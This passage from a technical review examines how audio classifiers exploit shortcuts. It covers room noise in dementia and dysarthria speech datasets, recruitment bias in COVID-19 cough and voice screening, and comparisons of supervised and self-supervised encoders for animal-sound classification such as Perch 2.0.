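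| Recordings | Full recording | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, cleaned | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | not tested | 61.3% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, cleaned | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

On the original Pitt recordings, the silences gave the best score. Cleaning applied a noise gate, which turns down each frequency band when its level falls below an estimated noise threshold, and then scaled every recording to the same peak level. This lowered the score by 15 points for full Pitt recordings but barely lowered it for the Mandarin ones. The cleaning therefore doesn't seem to damage the signs of disease in general, and most of those 15 points probably came from the recording conditions.

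A program can score above 50% on an unbalanced collection by always giving the more common answer. Liu and colleagues drew on 168 people with Alzheimer's disease and 99 without, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time if the silent recordings had the same mix. The 63.1% on cleaned silence is no better than that. The score on the Mandarin silences is also no better than always answering "healthy", which would be right about 59% of the time. ADReSSo has nearly equal groups, and 61.3% on its 235 silent recordings is somewhat more than luck would usually produce, so a trace of the original noise may have survived the organisers' cleaning.

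Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, using each participant's diagnosis as the correct label. The model was right for 83.1% of the Pitt recordings and 64.1% of the Mandarin ones. An interviewer shares the participant's room and microphone but not the disease. Interviewers might well speak more slowly or prompt more often when a participant is struggling, but a model trained only on participants' speech had no chance to learn to link that behavior to a diagnosis.

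These results are hard to explain on the first view. Pretraining does not directly reward wav2vec 2.0 for recognising a microphone or a room, yet after fine-tuning on the diagnosis it classified silences almost perfectly. Conventional classifiers using 6,373 hand-designed features reached at most 87.6% on the same silences. The more capable system made fuller use of the shortcut, as the formula predicts.

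Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to background noise and other features of the recording environment. They do not identify the noise or explain why it differed between patients and controls.

### Five collections of clinical speech

Earlier evidence came from recordings of dysarthria, a difficulty controlling the speech muscles that follows brain injury or neurological disease. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, examined two collections built for speech recognition and later reused for diagnosis. The estimated signal-to-noise ratio averaged 3.7 dB for healthy speakers and −7.6 dB for patients in UA-Speech, and 2.1 dB and −4.0 dB in TORGO.

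Seven classifiers were each tested on speakers left out of their training. Given only the gaps between words in UA-Speech, six of them identified the patients with 84.5% to 100% accuracy. In TORGO, one classifier scored 71.1% on speech and 100% on the gaps.

The exception in UA-Speech was a frozen wav2vec 2.0 encoder with a small head. It scored 58.3% on the gaps and 54.8% on speech, where always answering "patient" would score 53.6%. It had learned neither the shortcut nor how to detect dysarthria. When Schu and colleagues fine-tuned part of the encoder, the score on the gaps rose to 97.6%.

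Jouaiti and Ma (2026) extended this kind of test to five collections in *All I Hear is Noise?*. They trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, on the non-speech segments joined together, and on the full recording. The first second is informative because it often comes before the participant speaks. It contained no detectable speech in 85% of the TORGO recordings and 84% of the depression interviews, for example, but in only 10% of the recordings in Neurovoz, a Spanish collection on Parkinson's disease.

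The scores below come from an ensemble of decision trees that classified wav2vec 2.0 embeddings of the raw recordings. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so for that dataset the classifier predicted the recording site instead of a diagnosis.

| Collection | Target | Speakers | First second | Non-speech | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
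| TORGO | Dysarthria | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The measure is the weighted F1. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision, the share of answers naming that class that are right, and its recall. The weighted version averages over the classes in proportion to their size. This makes it generous to a classifier that has learned nothing when one class is much larger. If the larger class makes up a share $p$ of the test data, a program that always names it scores

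$$F_{\text{constant}} = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

In DAIC, 209 of the 275 people are not depressed, so $p = 0.76$ and the constant answer scores 0.66. The raw DAIC scores with the two sets of hand-designed features ranged from 0.66 to 0.75. Even a score of 0.74 may be no better than the constant answer, because Jouaiti and Ma used a single held-out set of about a fifth of the speakers. That is about 55 people, of whom about 13 would be expected to be depressed. If only 10 were, the constant answer would have scored 0.74.

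So the three equal scores for DAIC may mean only that the classifiers learned little from any of the audio. Bhalla and colleagues' results on the same collection also suggest this. The best of their 12 frozen encoders had an AUC of 0.65 for depression, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.82, which includes chance.

TORGO has the opposite problem. Its scores are high, but a fifth of its 15 speakers is only three people, too few to make a difference between 0.87 and 0.90 meaningful. Schu and colleagues provide better evidence about TORGO because they tested every speaker in turn and used several methods. Jouaiti and Ma do add a useful check on loudness, which depends on the distance to the microphone and its settings. The features that most influenced their TORGO classifier concerned loudness, but after they scaled the recordings to the same average level, the non-speech score was still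 0.92, so loudness wasn't the only cue available.

The two Parkinson's collections give less support to the view that confounded datasets are to blame. In MDVR-KCL, full recordings scored 0.15 to 0.35 higher than raw non-speech, depending on the features, as expected if the classifiers rely on the voice. With one set of features, removing noise raised the non-speech score from 0.52 to 0.87, but the test set had only seven or eight people, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from that. The Neurovoz recordings were reportedly all made in the same environment with the same equipment. Neurovoz's non-speech scores of 0.65 to 0.71 are above the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing, but with about 22 test speakers, they could still be partly luck.

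The UCLASS recordings contain cues to the site where they were made, and these cues are easier to detect when nobody is talking. This can't establish that any diagnostic classifier uses them. Jouaiti and Ma write that they have not shown that all the performance comes from confounding, and that they have not located the cues.

### Real signs of illness between the words

A high score on non-speech segments does not prove that a classifier is using room acoustics, because illness can be audible when nobody is speaking, most clearly in pauses. The multicentre study *Speech silence character as a diagnostic biomarker of early cognitive decline* treats silence in speech as a possible sign of early decline. In the review *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis*, 15 of the included studies emphasise the number, frequency and length of pauses as a valid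 marker. *Automated pause analysis of connected speech from story recall* compared 25 people with mild cognitive impairment and 25 without, matched on age, sex, race and education. The impaired group paused for longer on average, in recordings that the researchers had already cleaned of noise.

Breathing is another candidate, especially in lung disease or when the muscles are weak. Software that separates speech from silence may also miss quiet or slurred words, which would leave more of a patient's voice than a healthy person's in the segments labeled silent. Scaling every recording to the same peak level amplifies the background noise more when the voice is weak, so the noise then carries information about the voice. A weak voice also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio even if the room is unchanged, so some of the difference that Schu and colleagues measured could be a symptom.

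For the Pitt corpus, the controls address this objection fairly well. Joining the silences removed the length of each pause. The total length of silence could still have been a cue, but cleaning doesn't change it, and accuracy on cleaned silence fell to chance. The noise gate may have removed faint breathing along with the noise, so cleaning alone can't rule out breath as the cue. The Mandarin recordings help here, because people with Alzheimer's disease in Shanghai presumably breathe much like those in Pittsburgh, yet their silences didn't predict the diagnosis. The interviewer test is stronger evidence, because an interviewer's speech contains neither the patient's breath nor the patient's pauses, except where the two briefly talk at once.

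The evidence from TORGO is less conclusive. Jouaiti and Ma joined the non-speech segments, which removes the length of individual pauses as a cue but leaves breathing and missed speech. The similar result on UA-Speech doesn't rule out these cues, because the patients in both collections have related conditions. A few seconds of audio recorded in the empty room before each participant came in would have been a better test, since a classifier that could still identify the patients would be using the recording conditions.

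### COVID-19 and recruitment by symptoms

In the Pitt corpus, the shortcut was in the background sound. A shortcut can also be in the voice itself, where filtering out noise or testing on silence won't reveal it. The main example is research on detecting COVID-19 from audio. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that recordings of coughs, breathing or speech could reveal an infection, and 44 of them gave an AUC or F1 above 0.90.

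Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested this claim as part of the British government's response to the pandemic. They collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, of whom 23,514 were infected. Each person read out a sentence, breathed out sharply and coughed. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, including how they would split the data for training and testing.

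Some volunteers came from Test and Trace, the national testing service, which mostly tested people because they had symptoms. The rest came from REACT, a survey that tested a random sample of the population. REACT supplied a larger share of the uninfected volunteers than of the infected ones. As a result, the study included almost no infected people without symptoms. The table compares the study's mix of people with those of an illustrative general population, in which 2% are infected, and the matched test set described below.

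| | Volunteers | General population | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 33.4% | 1.3% | 46.5% |
| Infected, no symptoms | 1.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 17.5% | 19.6% | 46.5% |
| Uninfected, no symptoms | 47.8% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| Correlation of symptoms with infection | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUC from having symptoms or not | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Among the volunteers, 66% of those with symptoms were infected. In the general population the figure would be about 6%. Recruitment changes the odds of infection for people with symptoms $z$ as follows:

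$$\frac{P(y=1\mid z,\text{enrolled})}{P(y=0\mid z,\text{enrolled})} = \frac{P(y=1\mid z)}{P(y=0\mid z)}\times\frac{P(\text{enrolled}\mid y=1,z)}{P(\text{enrolled}\mid y=0,z)}$$

The last factor compares how likely infected and uninfected people were to enter the study. If it had been the same for people with and without symptoms, recruitment would have made infection more common in the sample without changing the odds ratio between symptoms and infection. Based on the table, the factor is about 29 for people with symptoms and about 3 for people without, an imbalance called recruitment bias. Enrolment is a collider, a variable that depends on two others, here symptoms and infection. Studying only people who enrolled can create a link between the two or strengthen an existing one.

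A classifier that could detect from audio whether someone had any illness, such as a cold, would therefore do very well on these volunteers. The presence or absence of symptoms alone gives an AUC of 0.85, close to the best audio classifier's 0.846.

Matching removes the link by selecting which people to compare. In an earlier version of the study that includes the full methods, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) grouped people who shared the same recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six yes-or-no questions. The questions covered cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether the person had any symptom at all. The researchers took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group, 907 of each in total. Exactly half the people selected from each group were therefore infected, so a classifier that uses only age,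 gender or these symptoms can do no better than chance.

They compared three classifiers on the spoken sentence:

| Classifier | Random split | Unfamiliar groups | Later volunteers | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAST | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.619 |
| Convolutional network | 0.834 | 0.776 | 0.804 | 0.623 |
| Hand-designed features | 0.796 | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.596 |

The classifiers in the first column were trained on a random selection of volunteers, and those in the other columns on a different selection. With the same training selection, SSAST drops from 0.800 to 0.619, a little smaller than the drop in the headline figures.

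The Self-Supervised Audio Spectrogram Transformer (SSAST) was pretrained on spectrograms from more than two million clips of speech and other sounds. It learned to reconstruct hidden patches of the spectrograms and identify which patch belonged where. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network on the test results. It scored 0.012 higher than the supervised convolutional network on the random split and 0.004 lower on the matched set. Neither self-supervision nor the amount of data kept the classifier from using the symptoms, although Coppock and colleagues believed their collection was the largest of its kind with laboratory-confirmed test results.

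The two middle columns show results from harder tests. The "unfamiliar groups" were people from regions, ethnic groups and first languages that the researchers had excluded from the training data, and the later volunteers joined after 29 November 2021. Both are reasonable out-of-distribution tests, and both gave an AUC of about 0.8. Neither revealed the problem because the same recruitment bias was present in both, and a test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the link that the shortcut depends on.

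Coppock and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of SSAST. Before matching, the embeddings clustered by infection, but the same clusters lined up with whether people had a cough and, to some extent, with age and recruitment route. After matching, the embeddings still clustered by cough, age and route, but no longer by infection. The researchers had cut silences from the recordings before training SSAST, so pauses and room noise between words are unlikely to explain much of the clustering.

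### Is a cough a shortcut?

COVID-19 causes symptoms such as coughing, so a hoarse or congested voice is partly a genuine sign of infection. Matching on symptoms removes both this information and the inflation caused by recruitment. The AUC of 0.619 therefore measures what the sound adds among people of the same age and gender with the same symptoms. It would underestimate how well the classifier would do in the general population.

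Coppock and colleagues dealt with this by building a second test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. SSAST scored an AUC of 0.733. A simple model given only a questionnaire on symptoms and personal details scored 0.757, and the two together scored 0.787. On an older public dataset, the questionnaire model had a larger lead, 0.79 to 0.68.

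The improvement from 0.757 to 0.787 is statistically clear, so the recordings did add information to the questionnaire. It is less clear that this information came from the infection itself. Coppock and colleagues tried two ways of finding confounders that they had not measured. First, they replaced each infected person's recording in the matched set with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. If a classifier based on hand-designed features relied on a sound peculiar to COVID-19, its performance should then have fallen to chance. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Second, they removed the people whom a deliberately simple model had classified correctly, on the theory that it was too crude to detect the disease itself. SSAST had a balanced accuracy of 0.51 on the rest. This second result is weaker evidence of confounding than it looks, because removing the cases that one classifier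 gets right will tend to hurt any similar classifier. The researchers call the evidence from both tests inconclusive.

Their definition of the target determines how to label the cough. They wanted a sound that the infection causes, that people could not notice and report themselves, and that would make screening more useful. A cough fails the second condition. In a monitor for patients who can't answer questions, the cough would be part of the task cue, and the only problem would be the exaggerated weight that recruitment had given it.

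### What better data can and cannot fix

Matching after the fact cut the test set from 11,121 people to 1,814 and the training set from 25,897 to 5,198. Training on the matched set raised the AUC only from 0.619 to 0.635 on matched volunteers, and lowered it from 0.621 to 0.604 on later matched volunteers. Removing the measured confounding from the training data did not reveal a strong sign of infection that the symptoms had been hiding. Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for matching at recruitment, so that fewer recordings are discarded, and publishing how each participant was recruited.

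It also works only for factors that somebody wrote down, such as age and cough, which are on the questionnaire. Noise such as the hum of an air conditioner usually isn't noted, so it is safer to record both groups in the same rooms with the same equipment, in mixed order.

Interviews can differ between groups even when the participants are well matched. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the participant's or the interviewer's words from clinical interviews about depression. In ANDROIDS, an Italian collection whose groups were matched on gender, age and education, a language model reached an average F1 of 0.98 with only the interviewer's words, compared with 0.79 with only the participant's. In two English collections, including the one that Jouaiti and Ma used, a second type of model picked up on questions such as whether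 the person still went to therapy.

Some of this information comes indirectly from the participant, since the interviewer's next question depends on the last answer. The effect also varied. On the test set of one English collection, the language model scored 0.53 with the interviewer's words and 0.68 with the participant's. Watawana and colleagues worked from transcripts, so their results concern the interview script and not its sound. But a classifier given the whole recording would also receive the interviewer's speech, even if the participants were matched.

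Confounding is unlikely to explain everything that clinical classifiers learn. Bhalla and colleagues trained linear heads on recordings from DementiaBank, the archive that includes the Pitt corpus, and applied them unchanged to a separate collection on aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The best encoder got an AUC of 0.94, close to the 0.97 possible with training on the aphasia recordings themselves. Recording conditions could explain that result only if they correlated with diagnosis in the same direction in both collections. However, the 0.94 is biased upward because it is the best result from 12 encoders. Transfer between the respiratory tasks was much poorer, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.69.

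A defender of self-supervision can also point out that Liu, Schu, Coppock and their colleagues all trained their final classifiers on labels, usually fine-tuning the encoder as well. Their results show that pretraining doesn't protect a model from shortcuts it learns afterwards, but not whether a frozen encoder with a carefully trained head would do better. Embeddings from a frozen encoder can contain enough information about the recording conditions for a head to use. Jouaiti and Ma scored 0.90 on TORGO's non-speech segments with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings that they had not fine-tuned, although Schu and colleagues got a near-chance result with a frozen encoder, which might seem to favour freezing.

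## The case for better supervision, from animal sounds

Each recording in the clinical collections had a single binary label, and in the worst collections a network could predict that label from background noise alone. Defenders of supervised training blame such failures on coarse labels and narrow data. They expect a network trained with fine-grained labels, varied recordings and strong augmentation (artificial alteration of the training clips) to transfer to new conditions at least as well as a self-supervised one.

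Fine-grained labels and varied recordings both weaken a simple shortcut. A label with 10,000 possible values can carry about 13 bits of information, and whether a room hums can account for at most one of them. Variety affects the recording-conditions term in the formula for confounded data. If fifty people have recorded each species on fifty devices, knowing the device helps little in predicting the species. This remedy overlaps with the one for confounded datasets, but it relies on volume and diversity instead of matching.

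Most of the evidence comes from bioacoustics, the study of animal sounds, where volunteers have labelled well over a million recordings by species.

### Aimed microphones and passive recorders

Volunteers upload these recordings to websites such as Xeno-Canto and iNaturalist, often from mobile phones. Most are focal recordings, in which somebody aimed a microphone at one animal and identified it. Conservation projects instead leave recorders running unattended. The resulting soundscapes contain distant and overlapping calls, insects, wind and long stretches without a call. Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer (2026) add in *MetaPerch* that volunteers favour popular species near towns, while monitoring projects often target rare species in rainforests or wetlands.

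The domain shift can be severe. *Addressing the Challenges of Domain Shift in Bird Call Classification*, by Witting, de Heer and colleagues, describes classifiers entered in the BirdCLEF 2024 contest on birds of India's Western Ghats. The classifiers had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out focal recordings and about 0.70 on the contest's soundscapes. Changes that raised the focal score beyond about 0.98 lowered the soundscape score. The classifiers also repeatedly detected an owl in audio without birds, perhaps because recordings of nocturnal species are mostly quiet and the classifiers had learned to use quiet as a shortcut.

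Domain shift can change the animals as well as the acoustics. *Can Tokens Compete?* (Miyaguchi, Gustineli and Cheung, 2026) describes the 2026 contest, set in the Pantanal wetlands of South America. Almost 98% of its focal recordings were of birds and only 2.4% came from the Pantanal, yet amphibians were audible in 77% of the labelled soundscape windows.

### How Perch 2.0 learns from labels

Perch 2.0 is a supervised model from Google DeepMind. Van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (*Perch 2.0*, 2025) trained it on 1.54 million recordings from Xeno-Canto, iNaturalist, a Berlin museum's animal sound archive and a collection of general sounds. Birds make up 89% of the recordings. The labels cover 14,795 classes, of which 14,597 are species and 198 are other kinds of sound.

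Training starts by cutting a five-second window at random from each recording. The label belongs to the whole recording, so the animal may be silent in that window. Such windows encourage shortcut learning, because the model can predict the species only from the background. The researchers also tried choosing windows around peaks in energy, where a call is more likely, but this made almost no difference to the AUC.

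The next step mixes windows from several recordings:

$$x = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2}}$$

The weights $w_i$ are random and add up to one, and the denominator keeps the overall level about the same. In the final settings, $N$ was between one and three. The target includes every species in the mixture, however faint, which prepares the network for overlapping calls. But mixing preserves the link between a background and its species, because the label of recording $i$ is among the targets whenever its background is present.

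The encoder is a convolutional network with 12 million parameters, small by current standards. It turns the spectrogram of the mixture into 1,536 numbers at each of 15 positions, five in time by three in frequency, and averages them into one embedding. Three heads then work from its output:

- a linear classifier, which predicts the species from the averaged embedding
- a prototype classifier, which learns four typical patterns per class and scores the best match at any position
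- a source head, which predicts which of the 1.5 million recordings the window came from

The prototype classifier can detect a short call that averaging would dilute. In the second phase of training, its predictions become additional targets for the linear classifier. This is self-distillation, in which one part of a model is trained on the predictions of another. Gradients from the prototype classifier never reach the encoder, so this classifier influences the encoder only through these targets. Van Merriënboer and colleagues suggest that the softer targets compensate for windows in which the labelled animal is silent. But the prototype classifier was trained on the same imperfect labels, so its predictions may repeat some of their errors.

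### Predicting the source recording

Source prediction needs no human labels. It treats each recording as its own class and trains the model to assign windows from different parts of a recording to that class. The best-known supervised model of animal sound therefore includes a self-supervised loss, although van Merriënboer and colleagues point out that one could equally call source prediction an extremely fine-grained classification task.

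The task, like contrastive learning on excerpts from one clip, rewards an encoder for recognising the microphone or the place. Chasmai and colleagues note that it requires the embedding to hold information that identifies the original recording. The microphone alone could not identify one recording among hundreds uploaded by the same volunteer, but it would narrow the choice considerably.

Perch 2.0 limits the risk somewhat. The selected model gave source prediction a small weight in the first phase and zero weight in the second. But the second phase had a very low learning rate, and nothing in it specifically removed what the encoder had learned about recorders.

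The source-prediction loss doesn't seem to have hurt Perch 2.0's performance on soundscapes. Chasmai and colleagues trained a similar network on the same four collections without source prediction or self-distillation, and it reached an AUC of 0.891 on BirdSet, a benchmark of bird soundscapes. Perch 2.0, trained with source prediction, reached 0.902 at the end of its first phase, before self-distillation. The two teams tuned their models separately, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

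### Results on BirdSet and BEANS

BirdSet contains seven collections of soundscapes from the Americas, Hawaii and Europe. The main self-supervised competitor is Bird-MAE-L, a masked autoencoder pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches of birdsong spectrograms. Its scores below also depend on labels, because either the whole network or a head was then trained on species labels.

| Model | AUC | Class-mean average precision | Top-1 accuracy |
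|---|---|---|---|
| Perch 2.0, no fine-tuning | 0.908 | 0.431 | 0.665 |
| Bird-MAE-L, fine-tuned | 0.886 | 0.440 | 0.601 |
| Bird-MAE-L, frozen with prototype head | 0.886 | 0.409 | 0.521 |
| Perch 1.0, no fine-tuning | 0.839 | 0.356 | 0.613 |

Average precision, like the AUC, measures how well a model ranks the clips for one species, but errors near the top of the list count for much more. Suppose a species calls in one of 1,001 clips and the model ranks ten other clips above that one. The AUC is 0.99, while the average precision is 1/11, or about 0.09. Someone who checks only the highest-ranked clips for a rare bird will care more about average precision.

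On that measure, fine-tuned Bird-MAE-L is slightly ahead of Perch 2.0, but only because of the Peruvian Amazon collection, where it scored 0.350 and Perch 2.0 scored 0.232. Averaged over the other six collections, Perch 2.0 leads by 0.465 to 0.455. Neither training objective is clearly better across all of BirdSet.

BEANS, the Benchmark of Animal Sounds, has twelve tasks, including identifying individual bats, classifying dogs and mosquitoes, and detecting gibbons in long recordings. Its self-supervised baseline is AVES, which Hagiwara (2022) built by adapting methods for human speech. Fine-tuned AVES averaged 0.817 accuracy on the classification tasks and 0.398 mean average precision on the detection tasks. Perch 2.0 reached 0.838 and 0.415 with a linear head on a frozen encoder, and 0.840 and 0.502 with a prototype head. AVES did better than Perch 2.0 on mosquitoes, spoken commands and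 whales.

Perch 2.0 also transferred to underwater recordings, although its training data included only a few dozen recordings of whales and dolphins, mostly made with phones above the water. With 16 labelled examples per class, a linear head on its embeddings distinguished killer whales, humpbacks and other underwater sounds with an AUC of 0.977. The same procedure with Google's specialised whale model gave 0.914.

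### Why labels might work so well here

van Merriënboer and colleagues also tried masked autoencoders, HuBERT and a contrastive method themselves, and none consistently beat their supervised models. They offer several explanations. One is a shortage of audio. A leading self-supervised vision model learned from 142 million images, about a hundred times the number of recordings on Xeno-Canto and iNaturalist. The gap is smaller than it sounds, since the 18,000 hours in Perch 2.0's training data contain about 13 million five-second windows, though windows from one recording resemble each other. Passive recorders could supply much more, and self-supervised pretraining on ocean recordings, the subject of *Drowning in Noise* (2026), comes up later in connection with noise.

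They also suspect that nobody has yet found the right augmentations for animal sounds, which would hold back methods such as BYOL-A more than supervised training. Labels are also unusually plentiful in this field, and research on images suggests that self-supervised models rarely catch up once a supervised model has hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

The explanation with the most direct support is that the labels are fine-grained. Van Merriënboer and colleagues trained simpler models on Xeno-Canto alone and merged the species into progressively broader groups, whose numbers correspond to genera, families and orders. They then tested each encoder on BEANS. The third column gives the most information one label could hold, the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes.

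| Labels | Classes | Bits per label, at most | BEANS accuracy | BEANS mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 10,906 | 13.4 | 0.837 | 0.398 |
| Genus | 2,398 | 11.2 | 0.820 | 0.389 |
| Family | 249 | 8.0 | 0.761 | 0.318 |
| Order | 41 | 5.4 | 0.608 | 0.217 |

Since only the labels changed, this is good evidence that coarse labels make a supervised encoder worse. An encoder trained to recognise taxonomic orders does not have to distinguish a blackbird from a thrush, so it may discard details that later tasks require. But replacing species labels with genus labels reduces performance only slightly, even though it removes more than three quarters of the classes.

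It is less clear whether finer labels discourage shortcuts. Two closely related species in the same wood share their background, so a network has to use the song to tell them apart. If the two species live on different continents, the network may be able to tell them apart by the insects in the background. It may also learn shortcuts for rare species. The training data average about 100 recordings per class, but the distribution is very uneven, and one person with one microphone may have made every recording of a rare species.

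Broad supervision also leaves some animals underrepresented. Insects make up only 4% of Perch 2.0's recordings. The specialised model in *Decoding Insect Song* (2026) uses both labelled and unlabelled audio. It outperformed Perch 2.0 on field recordings of grasshoppers and crickets, with or without labels from the site.

### Training for invariance

Labels can also tell an encoder which differences to ignore. Two recordings of a wren by different people differ in microphone, distance and background but share the species. Moummad, Serizel and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Invariant Representation Learning of Bird Sounds*, used this idea in a method called ProtoCLR. It pulls the embedding of each clip towards the average embedding of its species and away from the averages of others:

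$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot c_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_{y}\exp(z_i\cdot c_y/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of clip $i$, $c_y$ is the average embedding for species $y$ in the current batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches. ProtoCLR compares each clip with one average per species, instead of with every other clip as the older SupCon method does, which cut computation by about two thirds in the paper's setting.

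Moummad and colleagues trained the same kind of network in four ways on 684,744 focal recordings. They then averaged the embeddings of one or five soundscape examples of each species and assigned each remaining clip to the species with the nearest average. The table gives mean accuracy over six collections, where guessing would score 2.2%.

| Training method | Uses labels | One example | Five examples |
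|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | yes | 24.2% | 45.3% |
| ProtoCLR | yes | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| SupCon | yes | 20.5% | 39.5% |
| SimCLR | no | 17.9% | 31.3% |

All three supervised methods beat SimCLR, a self-supervised contrastive method that pairs two altered versions of the same clip. The comparison is nearly controlled, but cross-entropy failed to converge with one of the augmentations, so it needed a slightly different set.

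ProtoCLR did worse than ordinary cross-entropy, so explicitly training for invariance brought no benefit here. Cross-entropy already works similarly, by training the model to give the same answer for every recording of a species. The training data also contained no passive recordings, so ProtoCLR could only make the encoder less sensitive to differences among focal recordings, and this would have had to carry over to soundscapes.

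A more direct approach trains on passive recordings as well as focal ones and teaches the encoder to remove the difference between them. An extra head learns to predict whether a clip is focal or passive, and training reverses that head's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Witting and colleagues tried methods of this sort without success. They partly blame unstable training, but also suggest a more basic problem. Only the passive recordings contained long stretches without a call, so an encoder that made the two kinds of recording indistinguishable might have to stop distinguishing birdsong from silence.

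### Comparisons on the same audio

Perch 2.0, AVES and Bird-MAE differ in much more than their training objective. AVES has about 95 million parameters, eight times as many as Perch 2.0. In *Comparing Self-Supervised Learning Models Pre-Trained on Human Speech and Animal Vocalizations*, Sarkar and Magimai.-Doss (2025) report that AVES was trained on 360 hours of animal sounds, about a fiftieth of Perch 2.0's training audio. They compared it with HuBERT, which has the same architecture but was trained on human speech. AVES was clearly better on dog calls, slightly better on marine mammals and slightly worse on marmosets. Pretraining on that much animal sound was therefore not a large advantage.

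*AVEX* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison from the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that studies animal communication. It tested 19 encoders on 26 datasets and trained several of them on the same audio. The results below come from linear heads on frozen encoders. EAT is a self-supervised transformer that predicts masked parts of a spectrogram, and EfficientNet is a convolutional network in the same family as Perch 2.0. The BirdSet and BEANS detection columns show mean average precision, and the other two show accuracy.

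| Training audio | Encoder and objective | BEANS classification | BEANS detection | BirdSet | Individual animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | EAT, self-supervised | 0.704 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.362 |
| General | EfficientNet, labels | 0.651 | 0.246 | 0.098 | 0.397 |
| General and animal | EAT, self-supervised | 0.709 | 0.315 | 0.166 | 0.348 |
| General and animal | EfficientNet, labels | 0.800 | 0.362 | 0.279 | 0.531 |
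| General and animal | EAT, self-supervised then labels | 0.788 | 0.356 | 0.255 | 0.456 |

With only the general audio from AudioSet, whose labels name broad kinds of sound, self-supervision did better on three of the four measures. Adding about 12,000 hours of animal recordings helped the self-supervised encoder somewhat on BirdSet and hardly at all elsewhere, but it substantially raised every score of the supervised encoder, because those recordings came with species names. This is what one would expect if coarse labels, rather than the use of labels in general, cause poor transfer. An older comparison by Ghani, Denton and colleagues (2023), *Global birdsong embeddings enable superior transfer learning for bioacoustic classification*, fits this pattern. Supervised bird models beat every model trained on AudioSet, but among the AudioSet models a self-supervised one usually came first.

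The table still confounds the objective with the architecture, since EAT is a transformer with 90 million parameters and EfficientNet is a convolutional network with 5 million. The two EAT rows for general and animal audio avoid this problem. Supervised training on the same recordings raised EAT's BirdSet score from 0.166 to 0.255, though it also meant more training.

The usual test, which puts one linear layer on an encoder's time-averaged output, may also make self-supervised encoders look worse than they are. A companion study, *Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), tested heads that could use every layer and give more weight to the informative moments of a clip. Using all the layers improved every encoder, and the weighting over time helped self-supervised transformers most.

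*AVEX* also contains a result in favour of self-supervision. Miron and colleagues measured retrieval, which ranks clips by the similarity of their embeddings and needs no trained head. The AUC fell by an average of 0.01 for self-supervised encoders and 0.09 for supervised ones between BEANS classification, which is mostly focal recordings, and BEANS detection, which is all soundscapes. They interpret the smaller drop as better generalisation out of distribution. But the two sets of tasks differ in animals as well as recording conditions, and the supervised encoders started from higher scores. On the soundscapes, the self-supervised BEATs and the supervised EfficientNet scored nearly the same, at 0.722 and 0.712.

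Combining self-supervision with training on labels worked best. BEATs with further training on labels reached 0.832 on BEANS classification, 0.408 on BEANS detection and 0.294 on BirdSet. These results support the use of good labels, but they don't show that self-supervision is unnecessary.

### Shortcuts that transfer tests can miss

A high score on a soundscape benchmark shows that a model has learned something about the calls, but not that it ignores the recorder. If one type of recorder made all the test clips, its microphone may shift every clip's score for a species by the same amount, and neither the AUC nor the EER would change. The test would reveal the shortcut only if it mixed recorders or used a threshold fixed in advance.

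BEANS and the underwater tests have the same limitation as Ogg's experiments, because each head's training and test clips come from a single collection. For the underwater tests, the Perch team drew 16 training examples per class at random and tested on the rest. If particular hydrophones recorded particular whales, an embedding that preserved information about the hydrophone would have helped the head identify the whales. Shortcuts from Xeno-Canto probably don't explain the success underwater, but the new head could have learned others from the underwater recordings.

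Miyaguchi and colleagues trained simple heads on frozen encoders for a contest on Pantanal soundscapes. Perch 2.0 led BEATs by 0.866 to 0.777 on the public leaderboard, but only by 0.620 to 0.612 in their own test, which held out one recording site at a time. Some of the larger lead on the leaderboard might depend on familiar sites. However, their test had only 739 labelled windows from nine sites, and it ranked the encoders differently from the leaderboard.

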